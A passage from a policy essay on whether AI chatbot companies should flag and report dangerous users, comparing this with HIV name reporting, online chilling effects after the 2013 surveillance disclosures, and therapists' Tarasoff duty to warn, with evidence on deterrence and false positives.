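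The two sides also disagreed about how accurate the count had to be. The director of Maryland's AIDS Administration told the ACLU that it made no difference to planning whether the state had 200 infected women or 220. The ACLU added that HIV reports already left out everyone who hadn't been tested or had been tested anonymously. The CDC estimated that about two-thirds of infected Americans had been diagnosed in a setting that could report them. A system that met the 85% standard would include about 57% of everyone infected, and one that reached 76.5% would include 51%. That difference would rarely change where a state put a clinic, but it matters more when the government uses the counts to divide money between states.

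### Washington kept names for 90 days

Washington State's compromise avoided the worst problem with the Maryland code, because health officials saw the patient's name before they created the code. The state already required doctors to report AIDS and symptomatic HIV by name. From September 1, 1999, they also had to report people with HIV but no symptoms. Laboratories sent results to the state health department, which passed them to the counties. County officials could use the name to check the report, refer the patient to services and help notify partners. They had to destroy the identifying details within three months of receiving a complete report and keep only a code.

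The rules also limited what officials could do in those three months. Relias Media's *Key features of Washington state's HIV reporting legislation* explains that officials had to consider the advice of the patient's doctor before contacting the patient, unless they couldn't identify or reach the doctor. They could compare the names with other disease registries, but not with police databases, teacher certification lists or employment records. Staff who saw the names had to sign a confidentiality agreement every year. People who didn't want to give their names could still take an anonymous test.

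Jack Jourdan, the state official who helped design the system, acknowledged that after 90 days the department found it harder to track how long people lived with HIV or to recognise patients who had moved to another state. Officials in Pierce County, which includes Tacoma, also believed that the 90-day limit still allowed them to keep names indefinitely for patients they were counselling about risky behaviour.

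King County's *Summary of Washington state HIV/AIDS reporting requirements and regulations* reports that a CDC-funded evaluation from 2002 to 2005 found that Washington's HIV reporting system met rigorous quality standards. In 2005, however, CDC recommended that every state keep HIV cases by name, and linked this to future money from the Ryan White program, which pays for HIV care. King County, which includes Seattle, stood to lose $5 million. Washington began keeping names permanently in March 2006.

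The state then undid the deletions. A 2006 regulation, Washington State Legislature's *WAC 246-101-520*, required county officials to help re-establish the identities of people they had already reported. King County's staff went back to doctors, who still had the names the health department had deleted, and recovered them for 99% of the county's earlier HIV cases. These included people who had tested under a rule that the government would delete their names from its files within 90 days.

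### What settled the argument

As HIV treatment improved, AIDS statistics showed less and less about who was catching the virus. In 1996 new AIDS cases and deaths fell for the first time, largely because combinations of drugs kept infected people from becoming ill. In 25 states that reported HIV by name, people aged 13 to 24 made up 14% of HIV diagnoses between 1994 and mid-1997, but only 3% of AIDS diagnoses. A health department that looked only at AIDS diagnoses would have overlooked many of the young people it needed to reach. This was a strong reason to count HIV infections, but health departments could also have counted them with a good code instead of names.

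CDC's 1999 guidelines advised states to use names, but a state that used codes could still qualify for federal money if its system met the standards. The state had to report 85% of cases, keep duplicates and wrong matches to 5% each, and find out how most patients had become infected. Names made all of this easier because clinics already used them. In *CDC guidelines for HIV surveillance support call for name-based reporting* (2000), Helene Gayle, who directed CDC's HIV centre, calls a name the simplest way to enter someone into a database.

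Double counting is a better argument for a single national system than for using names. Three states and Puerto Rico had adopted four different codes by the end of 1999, so someone who moved between them could easily be counted twice. But CDC counted cases without names. States removed the names before sending their data and included a Soundex code, which turns a surname into a letter and three digits based on its sound, so Smith and Smyth both become S530. CDC's *National HIV Surveillance System Technical Guidance* (2022) still has states start looking for duplicates with this code, date of birth and sex. Soundex codes work much better than Maryland's because a computer makes them from a name the health department already has, and staff can check the original records when two cases look alike.

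The last states seem to have switched because of money. Eight states and the District of Columbia switched to names in 2006, soon after CDC linked its recommendation to funding. Maryland, which had told the ACLU in 1997 that it had no plans to switch, did so in April 2007. Vermont was the last state to switch, on April 1, 2008. Texas had given up its code because it worked badly, but Washington gave up a system that had passed its evaluation. CDC could fairly argue that using one method made national figures easier to compile. But CDC also added to the pressure by including a state's HIV cases in the national report only after the state had used names for at least four years, and the report for 2006 covered just 33 states.

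### What happened to the names

Health departments used the names to offer help as well as to count cases. By 2000, staff in Arizona and South Carolina were contacting everyone with a new HIV diagnosis to offer counselling and referrals to care. King County began routinely offering help with notifying partners in 2004, while it was still deleting names after 90 days, so that service didn't require a permanent list. A permanent list is more useful for finding patients who later stop treatment. Since September 2006, Washington's laboratories have had to report every measurement of the amount of virus in a patient's blood. If a patient's results stop arriving, staff have a reason to check whether the patient still has a doctor.

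Health departments have also begun using *molecular surveillance*, which compares genetic sequences of the virus from different patients to find groups in which it is spreading quickly. Names let staff contact the people in such a group, but patients' advocates worry that prosecutors could use the same sequences to argue about who infected whom. Studying the virus doesn't always require names. According to the ACLU, officials used Maryland's codes to find the first reported case of HIV subtype G.

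Federal law gives the strongest protection, preventing CDC from releasing its HIV data for criminal or civil cases, but CDC doesn't have the names. The states do, and their laws vary. In Washington, a court can order disclosure, and health officers can inform the local police if they have tried everything else to stop someone from endangering others. In 1999, CDC offered to develop an additional safeguard in which a state would encrypt its names and CDC would hold the key. CDC could then refuse to hand over the key if the state wanted the names for something other than public health.

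Fleming and colleagues found few security breaches after nearly two decades of AIDS reporting, but some did occur. Thieves stole a computer with the names of 60 people with AIDS from a public health office in Sacramento, and Florida prosecuted a state employee for illegally disclosing the names of people with HIV. The ACLU pointed out that a state can't leak names if it doesn't collect them.

### Does the comparison with AI companies hold?

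An HIV registry starts with a confirmed laboratory test, so nearly everyone on it has the virus. But if a list of users flagged as potentially violent were as inaccurate as the detector in the earlier example, almost everyone exposed by a leak would be harmless.

AI companies also have less need for names to avoid double counting. Health departments wanted names largely so that a patient who visited three clinics wouldn't be counted three times, but a company can already tell that three conversations came from one account. It may still count someone twice if they have two accounts or use two companies' chatbots, but that seldom matters for deciding what a model should refuse. The main remaining reason to identify a user is to do something about that person.

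Health departments mostly offer treatment to the people they identify, and after 1996 that treatment could keep people with HIV alive. An AI company has no treatment for someone planning an attack. Thailand's experience is a warning about identifying people without being able to help them, although a referral can still protect a potential victim.

Health departments are also more tightly bound by confidentiality law than AI companies are. A Washington official who discloses someone's HIV report without authority can face a $5,000 fine, a year in prison or both, while AI companies can largely rewrite their own rules on referrals. Legal limits can change too, however. The version of Washington's regulation that the state legislature now publishes lets counties keep the names beyond 90 days if they store them securely.

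The recovery of King County's names is the part of this history most relevant to AI companies. Suppose a company replaces its users' names with codes after 90 days, but a payment processor or a business customer still knows who they are. The company could restore the names if its policy or the law changed. Preventing this would require everyone who holds a record linking the codes to names to destroy it, and then nobody could use a code to find a dangerous user either.

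## Do people stay away when they may be identified or reported?

Opponents of name reporting predicted that people would avoid the HIV test if the government learned who was infected. Similarly, people might stop confiding in a chatbot, or stop using it, if they know its operator may call the police. The evidence is much better for HIV testing than for chatbots, because clinics counted how many people came for tests before and after the reporting rules changed.

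### Oregon offered a test without a name

Until December 1986, Oregon's public clinics took the name of everyone who came for an HIV test. They then let people choose an anonymous test instead, with the same counselling but only a number on the record. *Trial of anonymous versus confidential human immunodeficiency virus testing* (1988) compares the three and a half months before the change with the three and a half months after. First-time clients rose from 363 to 1,250, and the number of infected people identified rose from 36 to 85. Colorado and California had no such jump, so a national wave of interest in testing is an unlikely explanation. (The published summary calls the rise 50%, which doesn't fit its own counts, since 1,250 is more than three times 363.)

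The clients' answers suggest that anonymity explains only part of the rise. About 29%, or roughly 360 people, said they wouldn't have come without it, but the clinics had gained almost 890. Anonymity mattered more for finding infections. Of the 81 gay men who tested positive after the change, 39 said they wouldn't have come otherwise, and they make up most of the 49 additional infections. Some people may have overstated their fear, though. Of those who said they wouldn't have come without anonymity, 11% then chose the test that recorded their name.

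North Carolina did the reverse in September 1991, when it restricted anonymous HIV testing to 18 of its 100 counties. Over the next 16 months, testing rose by 64% in those counties and by 44% in the others, with the widest gaps among adolescents and among Black and other non-white residents. If the other counties had kept pace, they would have carried out about 14% more tests. Awareness of AIDS may have grown faster in the 18 counties, so the restriction may not explain the whole gap. In South Carolina, according to the ACLU, the number of gay and bisexual men taking the test fell by 51% after the state ended anonymous testing, and one AIDS organisation there reported that 40% of the people it served had gone to another state to be tested.

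### Two studies that seemed to disagree

Oregon and North Carolina changed whether patients could withhold their names, while name reporting affects people who have already given their names to a clinic. In October 1998 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published one study of each question, and newspapers presented the two studies as contradictory.

In the first, Allyn Nakashima and colleagues at the CDC counted tests at publicly funded sites in six states, for 12 months before and 12 months after each state began reporting names.

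| State | All tests | Gay and bisexual men | People who inject drugs | Anonymous test available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | −10.5% | −4.3% | −15.0% | Yes |
| Michigan | −2.0% | +5.3% | −34.3% | Yes |
| Nebraska | +15.8% | +19.6% | +1.7% | Yes |
| New Jersey | +21.3% | +22.4% | −0.6% | Yes |
| Nevada | +48.4% | +12.5% | +18.9% | No |
| Tennessee | +62.8% | −4.1% | +16.6% | No |

The falls in testing in Louisiana and Michigan were no larger than earlier trends predicted, and the CDC team concluded that name reporting had little effect. But total testing can rise while the people most at risk stay away. In Tennessee, tests of at-risk heterosexuals increased about sevenfold, which more than offset a small fall among gay and bisexual men.

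Other events also affected the counts. Nakashima attributed the drop among Michigan's drug users to the basketball star Magic Johnson's announcement that he had HIV, and said in *CDC recommends all states make anonymous HIV testing available* that the numbers had recovered a year later. Andrew Bindman, who led the second study, criticised the first for not ruling out such influences, according to California Healthline's *HIV/AIDS*.

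Opponents of name reporting often cited a larger fall in Michigan. Heather Sawyer, a lawyer at the gay-rights organisation Lambda, said in *Names reporting fallout continues in states' battles* that testing among the state's African Americans fell by 26%, but the article gives no source. The ACLU wrote that the CDC's figures showed testing had declined among African Americans in Louisiana, Michigan and New Jersey, but did not say by how much. So some decline in Michigan is plausible, but the 26% figure comes only from an advocate.

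Bindman's team studied 835 people with AIDS in seven states, of whom 192 had taken an anonymous HIV test and 643 a confidential one. On average, the anonymous group had learned of their infection 1,246 days before developing AIDS, compared with 718 days for the confidential group, and had spent 918 days in medical care, compared with 531. Anonymous testers still entered care earlier after the researchers adjusted for factors such as income, insurance and symptoms. But people who look after their health may be more likely to choose anonymous clinics, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the same people would have come just as early if those clinics had closed.

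The two results are compatible. Four of the six states in the CDC study still offered anonymous tests, so people there who feared the state registry could get tested without being added to it. The study is therefore good evidence that name reporting does little to reduce testing when people can test anonymously, but much weaker evidence about what happens when they can't. Nevada and Tennessee had no anonymous option and still had the biggest increases in testing, which makes a huge deterrent effect unlikely. But they are only two states, and the CDC researchers wrote that testing might have fallen further in the other four without anonymous tests.

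### Later counts

New York began name-based HIV reporting in June 2000 and kept anonymous testing. *Name-based HIV reporting doesn't deter testing* (Rauscher, 2008) reports that James Tesoriero and colleagues at the state health department found no fall in testing in public programmes, among Medicaid patients or during pregnancy. Their data covered about 22% of the state's tests and left out most private doctors. Those doctors' patients had more to lose from the change if they had expected their own doctor to keep the result private.

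In Texas, the share of people choosing anonymous tests stayed at its usual 15% to 20% after the state switched from codes to names, according to Relias Media. If the change had frightened many people, that share should have grown.

Washington's figures look worse. The number of people tested in its clinics fell from 35,533 in 1998 to 31,682 in 1999 and 29,313 in 2000, according to POZ, a magazine for people with HIV. But the state's 90-day rule took effect only in September 1999, and more than half of the drop came between 1998 and 1999. The counts also leave out private doctors and anonymous centres, where a frightened person would have gone.

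### What people said and what they did

People gave much more alarming answers when researchers asked what they would do. In a survey by William Woods and colleagues, described in California Healthline's *HIV/AIDS REPORTING* (1999), most men who had recently had unprotected sex said they would refuse an HIV test if results were reported by name. CDC's *HIV Testing Among Populations at Risk for HIV Infection* asked people in nine states both what they would do and why they had avoided testing in the past.

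| People surveyed | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 546 people at Los Angeles test sites (ACLU) | Would you seek a test if the county received the names of infected people? | 70.6% no |
| About 65 men at high risk (California Healthline) | Would you take a test under name reporting? | 63% no |
| High-risk people in nine states (CDC) | Are you likely to test within a year, with no anonymous option? | 73% yes with codes, 61% yes with names |
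| 556 of them who had never tested (CDC) | Was worry about reporting a reason? | 19% yes, but the main reason for only 2% |
| 761 high-risk New Yorkers (Rauscher) | Was it a reason for avoiding or delaying a test? | 5.1% yes, but the main reason for only one person |

People were far more likely to be afraid of learning that they had HIV. Asking people about name reporting also makes them think about a rule they may never have considered. In the nine-state survey, only 19% of people in states with name reporting knew that their state had it. Opinions could also change quickly. Woods's team found that 19% of the men who had refused changed their minds after hearing a paragraph about the public-health benefits.

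A rule can't deter people who don't know about it, so the reassuring counts might partly reflect ignorance. Delgado, Scheer and colleagues (2004) found some evidence against this in *Does Name-Based HIV Reporting Deter High-Risk Persons From HIV Testing?* They surveyed 322 people in San Francisco, 75 of whom wrongly believed that California reported HIV cases by name. Of those 75, 25 had not been tested in the past year, and only two of the 25 gave fear of reporting as a reason. The group is small and from one city, but the result suggests that many people who expect the state to learn their names get tested anyway.

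Charlebois, Morin and colleagues (2004) surveyed 208 people who had just come for an HIV test in California, and 67% preferred reporting by a code that never involved their name. If the state switched to reporting names, 51% said they would be likely to take a confidential test in the next year, and 76% said they would be likely to take an anonymous one. These percentages suggest that many would switch to anonymous tests, though aidsmap's *Reporting names would be a deterrent to HIV testing, Californian study shows* presents the survey as evidence that people would avoid testing. A year after California introduced codes, the researchers surveyed 226 people, and the share who preferred codes had dropped to 54%.

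People can also hide their identity instead of staying away. Among the men in Woods's survey who would still take a test, 42% said they wouldn't give their real name. Chatbot users can similarly sign up under a false name.

### The people most afraid

Some groups differ widely from the average. In the nine-state survey, 35% of untested gay and bisexual men in name-reporting states gave worry about reporting as one of their reasons for not being tested, compared with 11% in other states. Even among these men, it was rarely the main reason (3% and 7%).

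*Does HIV reporting by name deter testing?* (2000), which seems to draw on much of the same survey, looked separately at people who had put off a test. Among drug users who had eventually been tested, 26% in name-reporting states gave reporting as a reason for the delay, twice the share elsewhere. Name reporting may therefore have delayed some people's tests without preventing them.

Blood counts also suggest that people waited longer to get tested for HIV in states that reported names. HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, so a low count usually means that someone has had the virus for a long time. The ACLU cited a 1998 survey in which people who tested positive in name-reporting states had an average count of 225, compared with 304 in states without name reporting. The states differed in many other ways, including how easily people could see a doctor, so name reporting may explain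 only part of the gap.

The risk of punishment might frighten people more than a health registry would. *Nondisclosure prosecutions and population health outcomes* found that HIV testing among gay and bisexual men in Ottawa didn't change significantly after publicity about people prosecuted for not disclosing their infection. But *Associations between HIV testing and multilevel stigmas among gay men*, which covered nine US cities, linked laws that criminalise HIV to less testing. The Ottawa study followed one city over time, which avoids differences between cities, but its researchers warned that opposing influences on testing could cancel each other out. These conflicting results are more relevant to an AI company's referrals than evidence about health registries is.

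### Did giving up anonymity bring any benefit?

Supporters of reporting HIV cases by name argued that it would help patients, because health officials could guide them into treatment and warn their partners. Dennis Osmond and colleagues tested this by interviewing almost 2,000 people in eight states who developed AIDS in 1995 and 1996. In the states that reported HIV by name, 66% had sought care within two months of a positive test, compared with 67% in the other states, according to State Health Watch's *Impact of name-based HIV reporting is ‘exaggerated,’ suggests new study* (2000). After a year the figures were 81% and 86%.

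Partner notification was also about the same. In the name-reporting states, people who had tested anonymously told an average of 3.85 sex or needle-sharing partners, compared with 3.80 for those who had tested under their names, including partners the health department contacted for them. Osmond thought people gave officials the names of partners they would have told anyway.

Fears about name reporting also looked exaggerated. In *Name-based surveillance and public health interventions for persons with HIV infection* (1999), only 8.6% of those who delayed care gave name reporting as a reason, and none gave it as the main reason. But California Healthline's *HIV NAMES-BASED REPORTING* notes that more gay men in name-reporting states had delayed testing because they feared exposure.

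Four of the five name-reporting states also offered anonymous tests, which weakens the comparison between states. Some patients in those states had never been reported, so any effect of reporting, good or bad, would look smaller than it was. In Bindman's sample, from many of the same states, 23% had tested anonymously. If the share was similar here, a real difference would shrink by about a quarter. The comparison could understate deterrence by more than that, because the people who chose anonymity were probably the most afraid of being reported. The study also included only patients who had tested positive before their AIDS diagnosis, so it couldn't show why some people had avoided testing until they fell ill.

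Most of these patients were tested before effective treatment arrived in 1996. After that, losing touch with an infected person did more harm. Anonymity had once helped to double the number of infections found in Oregon, but from July 2014 the state required publicly funded tests to be confidential rather than anonymous. Oregon Health Authority's *Confidential HIV testing* notes that 12 other states and territories already had the same policy.

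### Searching and reading after the 2013 disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from large internet companies through a programme called PRISM. Unlike the HIV rules, this surveillance was front-page news for weeks. Researchers then checked whether people had become more cautious online.

*Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014) contains Tucker's summary of a study in which she, at MIT, and a coauthor had people rate how likely each of 282 search terms was to get them into trouble with the government or with a friend. US searches for terms rated as risky with the government fell by about 5%. In the ten largest US trading partners, people also searched less for personal topics such as eating disorders, which suggests that fear of government surveillance can discourage people from looking up health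 information. The drop may partly reflect people switching to other search engines.

The legal scholar Penney looked at Wikipedia, using traffic from January 2012 to August 2014 for articles on subjects the US Department of Homeland Security tracks on social media. The method, called *interrupted time series*, fits one line to the data before an event and another to the data after it. In its standard form it is

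views in month t = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T) + error

Here T is the month of the disclosures, and D is 0 before them and 1 afterwards. The number b is the trend before the disclosures, c is the sudden jump or drop when they happened, and d is the change in trend afterwards. Separating c from b matters because a site that was already losing readers would have fewer views after any given date than before it.

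Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reported that views of terrorism-related articles fell by nearly 30%, and that views of the subjects people considered most sensitive fell even more. But The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) pointed out that the data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. People change devices gradually, so this gap in the data undermines a simple before-and-after comparison more than an estimate of a sudden drop.

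Salzberg (2019) made a more general objection in *Second Salzberg Declaration*, a court document that calls Penney's model "deeply flawed" and criticises both the methods and the data. Salzberg also examined the 48 articles separately, which is a sensible check because a war or a bombing can send huge numbers of readers to one article and distort a combined trend. The 30% figure is therefore much less secure than it appears.

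Any effect may also have been brief. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides who is visiting a site. According to Penney, Preibusch found that people's behaviour changed right after the disclosures, but the changes "faded quickly". Preibusch's data ended in January 2014, seven months before Penney's Wikipedia data did.

### What chatbot users might withhold

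People tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine, so they may have more to hide. In a 2025 study by Tran and colleagues, cited by Cheon and colleagues, users considered their chatbot conversations sensitive, and whether they accepted disclosure to others depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. Aggregate reports can leave out those details, but a referral has to identify the user, and accepting a long privacy policy is a weak form of consent. Users would therefore probably object more to referrals than to aggregate reports, though the HIV surveys are a reason not to rely on such answers to predict what people will do.

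AI companies could measure behaviour directly. After the Florida woman's arrest over her messages to Claude, for example, Anthropic could have used aggregate monitoring to check whether fewer people wrote about violent or suicidal thoughts. It would need fixed categories and a comparison between places where the arrest made the news and places where it didn't. Even then, news of an arrest may prompt some people to discuss violence, which could hide a drop among others. To distinguish users who stopped raising the subject from those who left altogether, the company would also need to follow accounts over time, identifying each by a code.

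If a user stops mentioning his violent thoughts but keeps using the chatbot for work, the change is harder to notice than if he had left, and it may do more harm. He looks like any other user, so the company can't flag him, and the chatbot can't try to calm him down or suggest that he get help. Therapists face the same problem with patients who know that a threat may have to be reported.

### Leaving for a model that nobody monitors

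Users can also move to an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the numbers that make it work so that anyone can download and run it. If someone runs the model on their own computer, no company receives the conversation, so no company can flag it, ban the user or call the police. Using the same model through a website doesn't give this protection. A user who downloads the model can also retrain it to refuse less.

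Running a model at home takes some skill, and the largest models need expensive hardware. A small model that fits on a laptop is good enough for someone who wants to rant about his boss, but much less useful to someone who needs expert help to break into a bank or grow a pathogen. People seeking expert help therefore have a stronger reason to stay with a monitored service. A person planning a shooting may not need a capable model at all, and can leave without losing much.

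This kind of exit is worse for public safety than anonymous HIV testing was. People who tested under a number instead of a name still got counselling and a result, and the clinic could count them. Someone who talks only to a model they run at home is missed by both aggregate and case monitoring.

### Who would leave?

The people most afraid of being reported as having HIV were often those whom health officials most wanted to reach. Among chatbot users, fear of being reported is less closely connected to being dangerous. A woman who has unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby may be terrified of a police visit, even though she will never act on them. A man in a rage may not think about monitoring.

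Some dangerous users stay even after a company has caught them. Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account, and the Russian "Stop News" campaign also came back. But companies know only about the users who stayed or came back, so their reports would not include anyone who read that a company had reported a user and switched to a model on their own computer.

Harmless people would almost certainly make up most of those who leave, even if dangerous people were much more likely to go. In the earlier example of 500 dangerous users among 500 million, if half of the dangerous users and 1% of the others left, the service would lose 250 dangerous users and about five million harmless ones. The number of dangerous users still flagged after human review would fall from 428 to 214, while the number of harmless ones would fall only from roughly 3,000 to about 2,970, so the share of correct flags would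 drop from one in eight to one in 15.

The result changes if referrals mainly deter harmless people who write about violence, such as novelists and people who use the chatbot as a diary. Suppose half of the 3,000 stopped writing about violence and all the dangerous users stayed. More than one in five of the remaining flags would then be correct. A company that judged its monitoring only by the share of correct flags would see this as an improvement, even though it had found no more dangerous people than before.

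## What has the duty to warn done for patients, therapists and victims?

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. After two colleagues agreed that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital, Moore told the campus police and wrote to their chief asking for help. Officers took Poddar into custody, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of Moore's department then told the staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no further steps to confine Poddar.

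According to *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014), Poddar broke off contact with his therapist about two months before the killing. He killed Tarasoff on October 27. Nobody had warned her or her parents, who sued the therapists, the police and the university. The account of these events in the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) comes from the parents' complaint. The judges decided that the parents could sue the therapists, but not whether the therapists had been negligent.

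### What the court required

American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else. The court applied an exception for people who have a *special relationship* with the dangerous person, as a therapist has with a patient. A therapist who concludes that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty also applies if the therapist missed a danger that professional standards required them to see. The patient doesn't have to name the victim if the therapist can readily identify them. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else, depending on the case.

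The campus police had also heard about the threat and had questioned Poddar. The court held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. State law also barred Tarasoff's parents from suing over the failure to confine Poddar, so their only remaining claim was the failure to warn. This may be partly why people call it a duty to warn, although the court described a broader duty to protect.

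Professional societies told the court that therapists can't reliably predict violence, and the defendants argued that patients won't speak freely without secrecy. The judges answered that warnings might save lives, and that an unnecessary warning does much less harm than locking someone up unnecessarily. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," they wrote. But they told therapists not to reveal threats routinely, and to protect the patient's privacy as far as possible when they did. Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but objected to holding therapists liable for dangers they had failed to predict. He also doubted that therapists who had already told the police should have to do more.

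### Fifty states, several different duties

The duty became law across much of the United States within about a decade, according to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* (Herbert and Young, 2002). *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to, and four with neither rule. Other counts differ because lawyers disagree about whether a court has created a duty if it has only said that it would do so in the right case. Johnson and colleagues cite one count of 33 states with a mandatory duty and another of 27.

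Even California has had trouble settling what its therapists must do. It put the duty into a statute in 1985. *Back to the Past in California* (Weinstock, Vari, Leong and colleagues, 2006) describes how that statute, simplified jury instructions and two court decisions turned the duty to protect into a duty only to warn, until psychiatrists lobbied for a bill to change it back. According to Lior, a 2013 amendment replaced the words "warn and protect" with "protect". Therapists meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

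The bigger disagreement is over threats without an obvious target. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a teenager in county custody had said that he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if he got out, but not which child. The county let him go home on temporary leave without telling his mother about the threat, and within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The Supreme Court of California decided that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because there was no identifiable victim.

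The judges cited a calculation like the earlier one about chatbot users, in which a 95% accurate test of 100,000 people flags 95 future killers and 4,995 harmless people. They also thought that parents would soon ignore warnings about every released offender who had made a vague threat, and that warning the police would achieve little because the police had no duty to act. Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He argued that the county could at least have told the mother, who might then have kept a closer eye on her son.

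Washington State instead broadened the duty in 2016, when its Supreme Court decided *Volk v. DeMeerleer*. A man had told his psychiatrist about suicidal and homicidal thoughts over nine years of treatment, but never named his girlfriend or her children as targets. In July 2010, three months after his last appointment, he killed her and her nine-year-old son, tried to kill another son, and then killed himself. The court held that the psychiatrist had a duty to protect anyone his patient might foreseeably harm, and left a jury to decide whether these victims were foreseeable. Friends and relatives had said that nobody who saw him in the days before the attack thought he was capable of it. In Psychiatric News' *Court Expands Tarasoff Duties in Washington State*, the head of the American Psychiatric Association warned that the ruling could damage the relationship between psychiatrists and patients.

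*Smith v. Jones* (1999) is Canada's leading case on when a professional may break a confidence. A man facing trial for sexual assault had told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kidnap and kill prostitutes in Vancouver. The Supreme Court set three conditions for disclosure: a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of serious injury or death, and imminence. The group can be large, and a threat is imminent if it creates a sense of urgency, even if the attack may come some time later. The ruling allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the plan but didn't require him to. Under this test, a threat against the pupils of a particular school could justify disclosure even if the speaker hadn't chosen a date.

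### Therapists rarely lose in court

Therapists have done well, at least in court, since *Tarasoff*, which some early commentators predicted would ruin psychotherapy. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) found 70 appeals between 1985 and 2006. Johnson and colleagues report that the courts decided 46 of them for the professional and six for the person suing, and sent 17 back to lower courts. Therapists won when there had been no imminent threat to an identifiable person, when the victim already knew about the danger, or when the victim had received a warning and acted against it. The study couldn't count settled cases, which may include the ones therapists expected to lose.

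Therapists seem to fare better under clear obligations than under discretion. Soulier and colleagues found that laws requiring a warning protected clinicians best, and that seven of the 17 cases sent back came from places where the law permits a warning but doesn't require it. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but the pattern is plausible, because a therapist who has made the calls the law requires can point to them, while one who had a choice may have to defend it. Warning someone can also be risky, and at least one psychiatrist who did so was found liable for breaching confidentiality.

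In a survey by Yvona Pabian and colleagues, which Johnson and colleagues describe, 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's rule on the duty to warn, although only 10% said they were unsure. Many thought the duty was broader than it was. For instance, 41% wrongly believed they should warn the victim and the police even when the patient seemed unlikely to act or the risk was uncertain. Fear of a lawsuit may therefore lead therapists to report more people than the law requires.

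The police often weren't ready for the warnings. Researchers surveyed officers in Michigan and North Carolina in 1998 and 1999 and found that 45% of stations had received at least one warning from a mental health professional. Only 24% of the officers said their station had a policy on warning a violent patient's potential victims, and only 3% had heard of *Tarasoff*. This evidence is old and comes from two states, but it means that the number of warnings is a poor measure of how many people they protected.

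### Do patients say less?

Therapists say that the duty to warn has made patients less open with them. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, summarises several surveys. In one from 1978, 25% of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts, and in one from 1993, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. In another early survey, psychologists said they had become more likely to commit patients to hospital against their will, which gives patients who know this another reason to keep quiet.

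These surveys asked therapists rather than patients. Edwards points out that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, since bad results would help them argue against a law that exposed them to lawsuits. Therapists also can't easily know what a patient has decided not to tell them. But the surveys leave out people who never came to therapy because of the duty, so the true effect could also be larger. The HIV surveys show that people's fears about reporting can be a poor guide to what they do.

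The effect of a warning may depend on whether the therapist talks to the patient first. In a 1982 study by James Beck, therapists who had done so said the warning had helped the relationship or made no difference, while those who hadn't said it had done harm. These are the therapists' own impressions, and they may have found it easier to talk first with calmer patients. Johnson and colleagues still recommend talking to the patient first, because a patient who stays in treatment may be less likely to hurt anyone. In Poddar's case, the authorities' intervention left him without a therapist while he was still dangerous.

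### Did the duty increase homicide?

If patients hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, a law meant to save lives could cost some. Edwards, an economist, tested this by comparing homicide rates in US states before and after they adopted a duty, using death certificates from 1981 to 2003. The model, slightly simplified, is

log(homicide rate in state i and year t) = α·M + β·P + controls + state effect + year effect + error

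Here M is 1 if the state had a mandatory duty that year and 0 otherwise, and P is defined the same way for a permissive rule. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as one always having more murders than another, and the year effect accounts for changes across the whole country. The controls include unemployment, police spending and other crimes. α is then roughly the percentage change in homicide in states that adopted a mandatory duty, compared with the others.

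In *Doing Their Duty*, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Edwards (2014) estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicide by about 5%, or roughly four more deaths a year for every million people. The increase was about seven percentage points larger for killings by people the victim knew, which fits the theory, since patients usually threaten people they know. Homicide didn't start rising before the laws passed, and the laws had little apparent effect on car theft, robbery or manslaughter.

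The estimate still seems too large. Edwards cites research suggesting that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American figure is similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. The relevant group may be bigger, because the duty could also affect people who stayed away from therapy. But even if it committed 20% of homicides, its killings would have to rise by a quarter. Psychologists in Pabian's survey said that a case requiring them to warn or protect someone came up only about once every two years.

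The timing of adoption is another problem. Of the 32 states that Edwards lists as having or probably having a mandatory duty, 18 adopted it between 1985 and 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up murder rates in many American cities. Edwards controlled for this using cocaine arrests and drug deaths, but acknowledged that good measures of crack use are scarce. Car theft isn't a very good check, because it may not have risen and fallen with the crack trade as murder did. California, where the duty began, contributes nothing to the main estimate because its duty was already in force when the data start.

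If most psychologists don't know their state's rule, many in states without a mandate probably act as if they had one. That would usually make the effect of a mandate look smaller than it is, so it can't account for the 5% estimate. But their confusion makes it harder to believe that the exact wording of state laws changed so many people's behaviour. Economists have also found since then that this kind of model can mislead when states adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time, because it partly compares late adopters with states that already have the law. Newer methods could show whether the 5% estimate still holds.

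Edwards recommends abolishing mandatory duties or replacing them with permissive laws. The study only weakly supports this, because its estimate for permissive laws was too imprecise to show that they were any safer. Mandatory duties could still have saved some lives, since state homicide rates are far too noisy to reveal an effect as small as ten murders prevented a year nationwide. The evidence makes it unlikely that these duties greatly reduced homicide, but they may have done a little good or some harm.

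### New York collected the names

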